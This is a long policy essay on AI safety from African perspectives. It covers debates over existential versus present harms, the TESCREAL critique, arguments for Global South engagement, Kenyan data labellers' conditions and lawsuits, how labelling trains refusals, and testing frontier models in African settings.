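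Silva and Oduro have better evidence in a handful of papers about safety measures that backfire. Researchers found that toxic-language filters, hate-speech detectors and alignment training harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. A safeguard that treats a dialect as toxic isn't working as intended, whatever one thinks of Wynter. The same fault could affect African users whose English or home language differs from what the filter's designers expected, but Silva and Oduro's study does not test that. Its categories are Black and African-diaspora communities, and it is unclear whether it would count a paper on safeguards in isiZulu, which would name a language rather than a community.

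Interpretability (the study of what happens inside models), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training make up 72% of safety papers. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, cover the control of hostile models, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, and just one of those is on biological risk. These figures cut against the usual complaint that safety researchers are obsessed with catastrophe. They don't show what the institutes prioritize, because institutes and companies publish much of their testing elsewhere. But academic safety research, at least, seems to neglect both Orembo's deployment risks and the disasters that supposedly crowd them out.

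### Does existential risk distract from present harms?

Critics often say that talk of extinction distracts from harms people suffer now. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public sphere handles risk, quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It also quotes a *Washington Post* article in which critics said that believers obsess over one kind of catastrophe and ignore many others. These claims are about cause and effect, so evidence can bear on them.

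The best evidence concerns individual opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would read alike. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely this was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

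Headlines about existential risk from AI raised people's ratings of its capacity to cause such harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about bias, misinformation or job losses, and in the first experiment they raised it slightly. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051). The effect did not appear in the third and largest experiment. Hoes and Gilardi fairly describe the results on immediate harms as mixed, with no consistent sign of distraction.

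The commentary *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In the University of Zurich announcement, Hoes made the more careful claim that discussion of long-term risks does not come "automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. The experiments measured what people thought after reading a few headlines, whereas critics also worry about the effects of years of news coverage and about how ministers, funders and researchers use limited time and money.

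All the participants lived in the United States or Britain, so the study supports no conclusion about African policy. Even a perfect replication in Nairobi or Dakar would have limited value, because a survey of the public does not measure how a ministry divides its staff. African governments have also said little about catastrophic risk, so their own statements are unlikely to have caused much distraction. If distraction happens in Africa, it probably comes through foreign donors, conference agendas and the kinds of research that attract grants. Comparing grant records from before and after 2023, when AI safety rose up the international agenda, would be a better test than looking at headlines.

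In Silva's data on conference papers, safety papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total between 2020 and 2025, while ethics papers held steady at 5% to 7% and grew in number from 318 to 1,213. This is only a rough check on the distraction claim, since ethics research might otherwise have grown faster and conference papers do not show where the money went. Still, the figures do not fit the simplest version of the claim, that ethics research shrinks as safety research grows.

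In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about existential risk have failed to produce lasting public engagement, and that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. If the same is true in African countries, organisations that care about catastrophic risk would do well to start with present harms, which is roughly what their critics want.

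### The critique of existential risk as an ideology

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres criticised the ideas behind the safety movement. As Silva and Oduro report it, their argument has four steps:

1. Leading thinkers and organisations in AI safety draw on a cluster of movements that Gebru and Torres call TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism.
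2. These movements took over ideas about intelligence and IQ from early eugenics, the programme of improving humanity through selective breeding.
3. They promise a utopia through superintelligent machines and warn that the same machines could destroy everyone. Many adherents also judge outcomes by total welfare, so harm to one group looks small beside extinction.
4. The field's ranking of risks therefore reflects an ideology, although its members present it as concern for all humanity.

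The obvious reply is that the origin of an idea does not settle whether it is true. Whether a model can help an amateur culture a virus has to be tested in a laboratory, and the result would be the same if a eugenicist had asked the question first. Gebru and Torres could answer that they are criticising the ranking of risks, which does depend on values. That is fair, but they would then have to show that the ranking needs the values they criticise, and much of it does not. Someone can want to prevent an engineered epidemic that kills thousands in Kinshasa next year without believing in cosmism or caring about people in the year 3000.

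The critique works best against an argument made by the physicist Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute. Silva and Oduro quote him as saying that once everyone is extinct, other problems "cease to even matter". That is true, but it doesn't show that preventing extinction should come first. If the chance of extinction were one in a billion, few people would give up protection against police surveillance to reduce it. People who put extinction first must either estimate its probability or give enormous weight to people who do not yet exist, and critics are right to ask which they are doing. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, gave a more ordinary reason. He thought machines might become much smarter than people and replace them, and he considered this a graver threat than discrimination. Critics can dispute that forecast without discussing eugenics.

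In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) of the University of Tunis criticises two widely read works of 2025, *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He traces both to an older chain of claims that machines will rapidly improve themselves, become superintelligent and have lethally misaligned goals, and he examines each claim. Refuting any one of them would weaken the extinction forecast, even for readers sympathetic to longtermism. The risk of catastrophic misuse would remain, because it depends on none of these claims.

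### The case for attention to highly capable AI

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, make the opposing case without any of this ideology. Their paper appeared at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Cecil Abungu, a lead author, coordinates the ILINA Program, a Kenyan research group. By "highly capable AI" they mean systems that do economically valuable tasks at least as well as people, which they expected within five to ten years. Their argument is:

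1. Such systems will probably arrive and spread to every country.
2. They will do more damage where institutions are weak, wars recur, economies depend on cheap labour, and people trust technology.
3. Once the systems exist, governments in these countries will have few ways to protect people at home.
4. So these countries should use the influence they have while the systems are still in development.

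The conclusion also depends on the countries having some influence to use, which is far from obvious. Abungu and colleagues suggest expert study groups, national policies on highly capable AI, and coalitions that press companies and Western governments, but they give no example of such pressure changing what a developer did. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) had already considered what part Global South countries might play in governing catastrophic AI risks. GovAI's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* concedes that rich countries may prefer to talk among themselves, because small groups agree faster and only a few countries produce the leading systems. It argues that they should still include the others because AI capabilities will spread.

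Suppose, then, that African states cannot influence developers at all. Several of the paper's six reasons for concern survive.

In their CIGI paper, Abungu and colleagues expect AI to take over office work that Northern companies now send abroad, and robots to do the same to low-skilled manual work later. A government that cannot stop this has more reason to prepare for it through education, tax and industrial policy. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance*, job displacement was already apparent in the Global South when it was still mostly speculative in the United States and Europe. The overall effect is less certain than the CIGI paper implies. According to Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026), it depends on which constraints hold poor countries back and whether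 AI eases or tightens them. For example, a country short of doctors may gain from cheap medical advice even as it loses call-centre jobs.

The argument from armed conflict also holds, though the relevant influence is over weapons and disease rather than AI laboratories. The paper counts about 31 conflicts involving states in Africa in 2020 and more than 50 between non-state groups in 2017. It predicts that AI will make weapons more autonomous and help novices design pathogens. Weapons reach these wars through foreign backers, smugglers and the adaptation of commercial products. Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates, for example, have been accused of arming the sides in Sudan. African governments can press suppliers, pass arms controls and improve disease surveillance without help from a laboratory in California.

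Abungu and colleagues give authoritarian misuse as one reason for African states to care about AI safety. They warn that rulers could use tireless AI agents to watch dissidents, censor speech and intimidate opponents, and that AI weapons might never refuse an order to fire on a crowd. They cite existing surveillance of journalists and politicians in Uganda and Zimbabwe. Privacy laws, honest courts and limits on what police forces may buy would all help, even in countries with little influence over AI developers. But the governments that would have to adopt these protections are the ones that citizens need protection from, so the argument suits lawyers, journalists and voters better than states. Abungu and colleagues address civil society as well as governments.

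The evidence on manipulation is thin. The paper relies on surveys showing more trust in AI in developing countries, but the four countries it discusses by name are Brazil, China, India and South Africa, so only one is African. It adds that adult literacy in sub-Saharan Africa was 66% in 2020, against 89% worldwide, and the footnote for that figure leads to a safari company's charitable foundation. The worry is still reasonable, because a chatbot that knows a user well could mislead people who have little experience of such systems. Governments could respond with public education whatever developers do, but they could not make the chatbot more honest.

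The argument about culture depends most on who can influence a model's values, if its proponents are right. They say that companies build Western values into models through training data and human feedback, and that later training on local data can do little to change the foundations. Yet they also cite a study that attributes a marked shift toward more secular answers between OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo to feedback training, which companies apply after a model has learned from its main body of text. If that kind of training can make a model more secular, further training by an African university might move the model in another direction. The obstacles would then be access to the model and the cost of training, which are easier to overcome than persuading OpenAI to change its values.

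The paper's last reason is the risk of mass death from misaligned AI, but this argument fails because African countries lack the power to prevent it. A country can prepare for epidemics and power cuts, but no domestic policy protects it from human extinction. Abungu and colleagues point out that it would be especially unjust if technology that mainly benefits the North killed people in the South. That gives Africans a grievance, but it gives a ministry without influence no guidance on what to do.

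Their claim that domestic measures would achieve little is also too strong. They note that people can get round a blocked website with a virtual private network, that computing for a banned service may happen abroad, and that no regulator in the Global South had, to their knowledge, investigated the use of AI. But a block that some people evade still reduces use, and a state can decide what its own hospitals and police buy without blocking any websites. The lack of past investigations shows inexperience, but future ones could still succeed.

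If influence is small but not zero, part of the case still holds, because a study group costs little and the possible harm is enormous. But critics of longtermism distrust reasoning that multiplies a tiny chance of success by a vast loss. The economic and conflict reasons do not depend on that reasoning, so a cautious finance minister can act on them without believing that Kenya or Senegal will ever change a training run. *The Global South can’t afford to sit out the AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Rwandan newspaper *The New Times*, also argues against waiting, because AI tools already influence decisions in education, health care and finance.

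### African thought about the distant future

Abungu and colleagues also make a moral argument that extinction would destroy all future generations, and so conflict with the care for future generations in the traditions of many communities in the Global South. If they are right, concern for the far future does not come only from the movements that Gebru and Torres describe. Abungu and colleagues support their claim about these traditions with only one footnote, which cites the anthropologist Isaac Schapera's 1955 account of communities in southern Africa. Cecil Abungu's profile at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk lists traditional African thought on the long-term future among his recent research subjects, but names no publication on it.

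John Mbiti, a Kenyan philosopher of religion, published *African Religions and Philosophy* in 1969, and scholars have argued ever since over the notion that Africans lack a sense of the future. *African Time* (Widlok, Knab and van der Wulp, 2021) describes how the idea became a cliché, "Europeans have watches, Africans have time", and now appears in the official "vision" reports of African states. The Intergenerational Foundation's *Thoughts on our Obligations to Future Generations* (2022) presents nearly the opposite view, that in African traditions the chain of generations extends without limit. *Revisiting John Mbiti's Suspicion of Futurity* (2026), a conference paper, argues that rites of passage in at least three parts of the continent support Mbiti's claim.

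The two sides may be talking about different things, since Mbiti's claim is about how people think about time and Abungu's is about what they owe their descendants. A community could rarely think about the year 3000 and still believe that each generation must pass on its land, names and obligations intact. Extinction would violate that duty because no one would be left to inherit them.

A duty to pass something on would not support the longtermist ranking of risks, because it does not require anyone to add up the welfare of trillions of possible people and does not justify neglecting the living, who are also links in the chain. So if Schapera's example is typical of the traditions that Abungu and colleagues invoke, those traditions give a reason to oppose human extinction but no formula for weighing that risk against a failing clinic. One footnote and a short essay are also weak evidence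 about a continent with well over a thousand languages.

### A broad definition of safety

Segun and colleagues try to settle the argument by defining AI safety broadly, as a scientific field that deals with the "security, ethical, socioeconomic, environmental, technical, and existential" risks of frontier AI models. This definition covers labour disruption and environmental harm, and would also cover e-waste from discarded AI hardware. In a footnote, they distinguish safety from AI security, which protects systems from malicious interference, and from alignment, the technical work of making systems behave as humans intend.

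The wide definition brings AI safety closer to what African governments already care about. Segun and colleagues cite a World Economic Forum forecast that India and sub-Saharan Africa will supply about two-thirds of new entrants to the workforce in the coming years, and note that entry-level jobs look the most exposed to AI. Mass youth unemployment could do more lasting damage to an African country than many incidents that meet a threshold set in California. Including jobs in AI safety might also draw in officials who would not attend a meeting on misaligned models.

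A broad definition of safety also gives African researchers standing in the international debate. Almost all the recognised expertise on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control is in the countries that build the models, but people in Lagos and Johannesburg know things about biased lending and election deepfakes that others do not. Segun and colleagues similarly warn that a purely technical agenda could overlook the social and economic effects of AI.

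A scope this broad lacks focus, and the white paper already has this problem. Its definition mentions frontier models, but many of its cases do not involve them. They include Ugandan police cameras that officers say helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, and automated loan decisions that disadvantaged Black South African women. Another case concerns attacks on health workers during Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and the paper describes no AI in it. These problems are serious, but an institute that accepted all of them would need expertise in policing, credit law, epidemics and waste disposal before it tested any frontier models.

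The definition also does not help anyone set priorities. An African institute with ten staff might have to choose between studying job losses and testing whether a model gives dangerous laboratory advice in Swahili. Both count as safety, so the institute would need to estimate how bad and how likely each harm is, and check whether another agency already deals with it. Orembo's distinction is more helpful because it at least separates what a laboratory can test from what a regulator must monitor once a model is in use.

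A wide definition of AI safety can also hide neglect of particular risks. A government that adopts a general rule on reliable software can truthfully report progress on AI safety even if none of its officials has considered the risk of an engineered epidemic. An African institute with a wide remit could publish what it spends on each kind of risk, so that voters could see whether it spends anything on the risk of epidemics.

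## Data workers and the safety of frontier models

Africans have probably contributed to frontier AI safety most directly through data labour. Workers in Nairobi read descriptions of murder and child abuse so that OpenAI could train software to recognise such content. Other workers in the city, who moderated Facebook posts, are suing Meta over what the job did to them. African debate usually treats these cases as present harms, but they also affect how much people should trust the companies that warn of catastrophe.

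### How a label becomes a refusal

A chatbot learns to write from an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet and some of it abusive. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, an investigation for the magazine TIME, reported that even a team of hundreds would have needed decades to read through the text behind GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor. Developers therefore pay people to label a small sample and train software to do the rest. A filter takes four steps:

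1. The developer chooses categories, such as hate speech or sexual abuse, and writes instructions for applying them.
2. A worker reads a passage and assigns it to a category, and a more senior worker checks the label.
3. The developer trains a separate model, called a classifier, on the labelled passages until it can score new ones much as the workers would.
4. The developer sets a cut-off. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the cut-off is 0.8, the filter blocks everything above 0.8.

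A lower cut-off for flagging text catches more abuse but also blocks more harmless text, such as a survivor's question about how to report a rape. OpenAI used its classifier to check ChatGPT's answers before users saw them and to remove toxic passages from the training data of later models.

A filter stops an answer that the model has already written. To make the model itself refuse, developers need other kinds of labels. Workers write good answers, including polite refusals, and the model learns to imitate them. Workers also compare pairs of answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*. In the usual method, the chance that a worker prefers answer A to answer B is

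P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If answer A scores two points more than answer B, workers should choose A about 88% of the time. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers earn higher scores. If workers regularly chose a refusal over instructions for poisoning someone, refusals of such requests score well and the chatbot learns to produce them.

The worker's judgment comes near the start, and the later steps are calculations that depend on it. But the worker does not choose the categories, the instructions or the cut-off. Perrigo describes a labeller in Nairobi who asked OpenAI's researchers how to label a sexual story in which the victim's consent became ambiguous. The records Perrigo saw contain no reply.

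It is hard to establish how many of these workers are African. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how companies train their models, reports that OpenAI used 40 contractors for its 2022 work on making a model follow instructions, with 53% of them in South-East Asia and 17% in the United States. OpenAI published no such details for GPT-4 or later models. Claims about African work on refusals are therefore mostly guesswork, although African work on ChatGPT's filter is well documented.

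### Sama and OpenAI, 2021–2022

Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco, employed people in Kenya, Uganda and India to label data for technology companies, and marketed itself as an "ethical AI" firm. In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts with it, worth about $200,000 in total, for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. About three dozen workers in Nairobi did the work, with one team for each subject. The contracts have since ended, and pay or practice may have changed.

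Perrigo read hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four of the workers. Most of the facts about money are therefore well documented, but the accounts of working conditions come from a few people. The workers and the companies disagreed on several points.

| | Workers and documents | Sama's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
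| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | rare and unhelpful; some had only group sessions | individual and group sessions, available at any time |

Passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000. A worker who reads 250 passages a shift has just over two minutes for each, while one who reads 70 has nearly eight. The difference matters for both the worker and the quality of the filter, since two minutes is little time to judge a long, ambiguous text.

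All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a description of bestiality committed in front of a child. OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and counselling. It said it had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty and that Sama limited their exposure to explicit content.

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what the labellers took home. Sama said the rate also covered buildings, benefits and managers. OpenAI later put the total value of the partnership at about $150,000. If all of that went on hourly labour, it paid for 12,000 hours, and a raise of $1.50 an hour for the labellers would have cost $18,000. OpenAI could probably have afforded this, since it was reportedly discussing a $29 billion valuation within a year of the work ending.

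In February 2022 Sama also began collecting sexual and violent images for OpenAI, and a billing document lists some of them under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. OpenAI said it had never wanted such material, blamed a miscommunication and said it had not opened the files. Sama then cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. It gave the images as the reason, while four employees said managers told them that a TIME article on Sama's Facebook moderators had prompted the decision.

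Most of the labellers moved to other work without the monthly bonus of about $70 that Sama paid for explicit content, and some lost their jobs. One told Perrigo that they had objected to the cancellation: "for us, it was a way to provide for our families." Ending the work without doing anything else leaves the workers it harmed poorer.

### The Kenyan lawsuits

Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook posts for Sama, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. He alleged poor conditions and irregular pay, and said that Sama had dismissed him for trying to form a union. A larger group sued in March 2023, saying that Sama had sacked them and that Majorel, the next contractor, had refused to consider them for the same jobs. Most reports give the group's size as 184 to 187 people, although Business Day's *Inside Kenya's hidden deals with Big Tech* (2026) gives 43.

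Meta argued that Kenyan courts could not try it because it had no activities in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. The Court of Appeal rejected this in September 2024, as TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions* reported, but it also overturned an order to pay the moderators' salaries until the case ended. The case has moved slowly since. A judge postponed a ruling due on 12 February 2026, according to allAfrica's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners* (2026). In April the court ordered a Meta executive, Laura O'Hanlon, to face cross-examination on her written evidence. This was a procedural step, though allAfrica's *Court Backs Facebook Moderators in Case Against Meta, Sama* made it sound like a victory.

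The larger case came before the labour court again on 19 October. Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026) lists accusations including human trafficking, modern slavery, union-busting and deliberate harm to mental health. None has yet been established, more than four years after Motaung first sued. The moderators want $1.6 billion, or more than $8 million each, according to Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). Meta says it requires contractors to pay above the industry standard and provide trained support on site. Sama says it offered four times the local minimum wage and unlimited mental health care. Sama's pay claim is hard to reconcile with the OpenAI labellers' payslips, though the moderators did a different job.

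The main medical evidence comes from Ian Kanyanya, a psychiatrist at Kenyatta National Hospital, who diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of the claimants. Their lawyers filed his findings with the court, and the *Guardian* reported them in December 2024. A specialist's diagnosis is stronger evidence than a complaint in a questionnaire, but the people he examined had volunteered and were seeking compensation. Some moderators had also lived through wars or poverty, and without a comparison group the diagnoses cannot show how much of the illness came from moderation. The court will need better evidence than press reports to settle that question.

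In a later case, 30 former moderators sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings in August 2026 (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). In November the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, called for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*).

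### A new rule on who must answer to workers

Kenya's parliament has meanwhile been rewriting the law on which these claims rest. The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill appeared in November 2024, less than two months after the Court of Appeal ruled against Meta. In December, while the bill was still before parliament, President William Ruto told representatives of Sama, who had approached him about the lawsuits, that "we have changed the law" and that nobody would take the company to court again.

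The National Assembly's majority leader, Kimani Ichung'wah, presents the change as a gain for workers. He told members that the old Employment Act assumed a physical workplace and that clause 10 extends the definitions of employee and employer to people who work remotely for outsourcing firms (allAfrica, *Parliament Proposes Law to Recognise Remote Workers*, 2026). Gig workers' leaders asked for amendments to three clauses that they said favoured foreign investors over Kenyans (Kipruto, *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*). Business groups wanted responsibility to stay mainly with the outsourcing firm, while technology workers wanted it to extend to the client that controls or benefits from their work.

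The business groups seem to have won. The National Assembly passed the bill on 19 August 2026, and in late September it awaited the president's assent. Internazionale's *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (2026), an Italian report, concludes that the amendments make firms like Sama answerable to workers and in effect free clients like Meta from that responsibility. Both accounts of the bill can be right, since a remote labeller may gain a legal employer but lose the right to sue the company behind it. Ruto's promise looks wrong either way, because Sama would remain answerable. New laws do not usually apply to past events, so the existing lawsuits will probably continue. Future claimants may be able to sue only an outsourcing firm that has few assets and depends on a few contracts.

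Kenya is also considering duty-of-care standards for AI companies and outsourcing firms, covering safety, fair treatment and wellbeing, according to a notice from Radio Generation. Such standards could protect workers better than a lawsuit, but only if inspectors can enter the workplace.

### Workers' organisations and current pay

Moderators voted to form a union after TIME investigated content moderation for Facebook, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI*. The African Content Moderators Union now supports lawsuits, does research, and speaks publicly for workers whom confidentiality clauses had kept quiet. Annotators, who label data, launched the separate Data Labelers Association in Nairobi in 2025.

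*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025) has five of the union's leaders among its co-authors. The union sent a questionnaire through its network, and 81 people replied, nearly all moderators and nearly all in Kenya. Of the 58 who gave their pay, 47 earned $500 a month or less, against a national average of $590. (The paper gives 42, apparently because it leaves out five people who earned under $100.) Of the 63 who described their difficulties, 54 reported high emotional stress and 52 feared reprisals for speaking up.

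*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 134 data workers in Kenya, 120 of whom had labelled data. The most common pay band was $200 to $300 a month, and about half worked 40 to 60 hours a week. Someone in the middle of both ranges earns around $1.15 an hour, which is less than the lowest rate TIME reported at Sama four years earlier. The comparison is rough, because the workers in that pay band may not be the ones working those hours. Sixty respondents saw graphic content every day, and those who saw more of it were not paid more.

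Both surveys reached people through workers' organisations, which probably attract dissatisfied workers, and 67 of Pidoux's 81 respondents were unemployed, so neither survey can be used to calculate an industry average. Both found that pay is low, however, and the companies have not published payroll data that would show otherwise.

Pidoux and colleagues also mapped the industry and concluded that 17 firms operate in 43 African countries. Only ten of the 17 have active operations on the continent, and the map lists one of them, Africashore, with an implausible three million-plus employees. The map is useful as a list of companies but not as a measure of size.

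Most of this evidence comes from Kenya. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) describes a different arrangement, in which people take small tasks from platforms such as Appen and Microworkers as "independent work providers". A Kenyan moderator has an outsourcing firm to sue, but an Egyptian who labels pictures at home for several platforms may have no employer to sue.

### Automation

Pidoux and colleagues note that companies use moderators' decisions to train automatic detection systems, which may replace the moderators. Developers can also do without some human labels. In 2022 Anthropic described a method in which a model judges its own answers against written rules, and the company used these judgments instead of human ones to train the model to avoid harmful answers. This spares people from reading harmful material, but it also removes the income from that work.

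It is unclear how far automation has cut African data workers' jobs. Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi in April 2026, saying that Meta had ended a major contract. The Associated Press report does not mention automation. A client may end a contract because software has become cheaper, but no public evidence shows that Meta did. The two surveys record conditions at a single time, so they cannot show whether demand is falling. If demand fell on platforms like those in Egypt, workers would receive fewer tasks and nobody would announce a layoff.

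### What this has to do with catastrophic risk

Some writers argue that African workers already contribute to frontier safety and get neither credit nor reward for it. There is good evidence that they contribute to ordinary product safety. OpenAI confirmed that Sama's workers contributed to a tool that it built into ChatGPT. In the December 2025 survey, 51 people said they had worked directly for OpenAI, which may well include work through a contractor. Sama's text project had only three dozen workers, so if the answers are accurate, OpenAI has probably used other Kenyan labour too.

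The link to catastrophe is much weaker. Sama's teams labelled sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. A filter that blocks help with biological weapons uses the same technique, but it needs examples that a specialist would recognise as dangerous, or a substitute for them. In 2025 Anthropic described filters against chemical and biological misuse that it had trained on examples a model wrote from a list of rules. It would therefore be an exaggeration to credit Nairobi's labellers with preventing an engineered pandemic. They deserve decent pay regardless, because their work is useful and it harms them.

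The complaint that safety definitions leave these workers out is mostly correct. Anthropic's four capability thresholds, OpenAI's framework and the British institute's research priorities all concern what models can do, and none covers the people who label the data. The 2025 International AI Safety Report is an exception. It discusses this hidden labour, which it calls "ghost work", alongside the gap between rich and poor countries in AI research. The Partnership on AI, an industry body to which OpenAI belongs, has also written of the "precarious working conditions" of such workers. The subject is discussed in the ethics of AI supply chains but is almost absent from the documents used to decide when a model is too dangerous to release.

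Another objection is that Africans may discount warnings of extinction from companies that underpay the people who clean up their models. OpenAI fits this description, but Meta, the main defendant in Kenya, fits it less well and was not among the three developers whose safety policies Ireri and colleagues compared. No survey has measured whether labour disputes make African officials or voters doubt warnings about frontier AI.

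A company's treatment of its contractors doesn't prove or disprove its warnings, but it is relevant to whether outsiders should believe what it says about its own safeguards. OpenAI told TIME that it had believed counselling was available and exposure to explicit content was limited, but the workers described different conditions. Either the workers were wrong or OpenAI had relied on assurances it did not check, and a regulator could not have told which from OpenAI's statement alone. The same problem arises when a developer reports that its safeguards against weapons misuse are adequate. I give this problem more weight than hypocrisy because governments can respond to it by asking for inspection by someone the company does not employ.

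Harm to data workers and catastrophic risk mostly need different remedies. Better pay, limits on exposure, counselling and a right to sue the client would help labellers, while model testing and disease surveillance would help protect against engineered viruses. African states also have more power over the treatment of data workers. A Kenyan court has established that it can try Meta over moderators in Nairobi, whereas no African government has shown that it can change how a company in California trains a model. A labour ministry that waits for a global agreement on frontier AI before protecting these workers would be neglecting a problem it can already act on.

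The remedies overlap in two places, the first of which is the freedom to report problems. Of the 63 workers who described their difficulties to Pidoux and colleagues, 42 complained of strict confidentiality agreements. A labeller who notices that instructions are confused, or that colleagues are guessing to meet a quota, has found a flaw in a safety system but has good reason to keep quiet. California's SB 53 protects employees who warn of catastrophic risk only if their job is to assess or manage such risks, so it would almost certainly not cover a contractor's employee in Nairobi.

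The other is moderation during a war. A case that returned to Kenya's High Court on 12 November 2026 accuses Meta's algorithms of spreading hatred in Ethiopia during the Tigray conflict. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) recounts the murder of Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor whom men shot outside his home three weeks after the first Facebook post inciting people against him. His son is one of the petitioners. The court has not decided whether Meta was responsible, and Facebook's algorithms are not frontier models. But Pidoux and colleagues report that platforms give little moderation to such regions and languages, even though African workers moderate posts for Western markets. If AI-written propaganda ever helps to start a massacre, how many moderators can read Amharic or Tigrinya, and whether they have time to think, could affect how many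 people die.

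## Testing frontier models for severe harm in African conditions

In February 2026 Ireri and colleagues proposed a way to look for severe harms that developers miss because their tests ignore African conditions. They explain which harms count as severe, how to trace the way one might arise, and how to run tests on a small budget. Their research plan includes no test results. Other researchers have tested models in African languages, but mostly for much less severe harms.

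### Why a safe result may not carry over

Developers design and check most safety evaluations in Western settings, where the power stays on and trained staff can catch a model's mistakes. The findings may not hold in other settings, a problem Ireri and colleagues call a portability gap. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, compared with the 4.45 that the World Health Organization considers necessary for universal coverage.

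A failure in one service can also spread to others. A clinic needs electricity for its refrigerators and a phone network to report an outbreak, so a power cut can disrupt medical care and then disease surveillance. Testers who examine a model by itself will miss these knock-on effects.

The issue is pressing because deployment has started. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary health clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. About 1% of the world's health data comes from Africa, so a model may have learned little about the diseases and patients there. African medical schools also teach from foreign research, and their graduates manage, but Ireri and colleagues argue that these doctors keep learning from their patients, whereas a model may not adjust to local disease patterns unless somebody trains and tests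 it to do so.

They also argue that testers can only ever cover a tiny fraction of the combinations of user, language, task and surroundings a model can meet, and that this fraction should include African conditions. This is persuasive, but it would equally support tests in rural Bolivia or Nepal. The figures on electricity and staff describe the settings rather than the models, so they give a reason to expect portability failures but don't show how common or serious such failures are.

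### How much harm counts as severe

Ireri and colleagues define critical harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or a loss of 5% of a country's annual GDP. They based the number of deaths on recent African disasters. The 2010 post-election crisis in Côte d'Ivoire killed at least 3,000 people in five months. In November 2020, attackers killed hundreds of civilians in the Ethiopian town of Axum in about 24 hours, and Boko Haram killed between 150 and 2,000 people in the Nigerian town of Baga within five days.

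These cases led them to a two-tier definition that covers thousands of casualties over months or hundreds within weeks. But the definition they finally recommend to other researchers mentions only thousands, so Axum would meet the first definition but not the final one. An evaluator who wants to include sudden massacres should use the two-tier one.

Their argument about money starts from a loss of $200 billion, which is in the range that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats as severe.

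| Country | GDP | Years of output lost in a $200 billion disaster | 5% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $3.6 trillion | 0.06 | $180 billion |
| Kenya | $130 billion | 1.5 | $6.5 billion |
| São Tomé and Príncipe | $822 million | 243 | $41 million |

The loss is about 6% of a year's output for Britain, whose government could cover much of it from reserves and borrowing. For Kenya, which has $10 billion in foreign reserves, it is about 150%. Comparing the loss with reserves is crude, because a country doesn't need foreign currency to replace every destroyed building, but the companies' threshold is still far too high for African economies.

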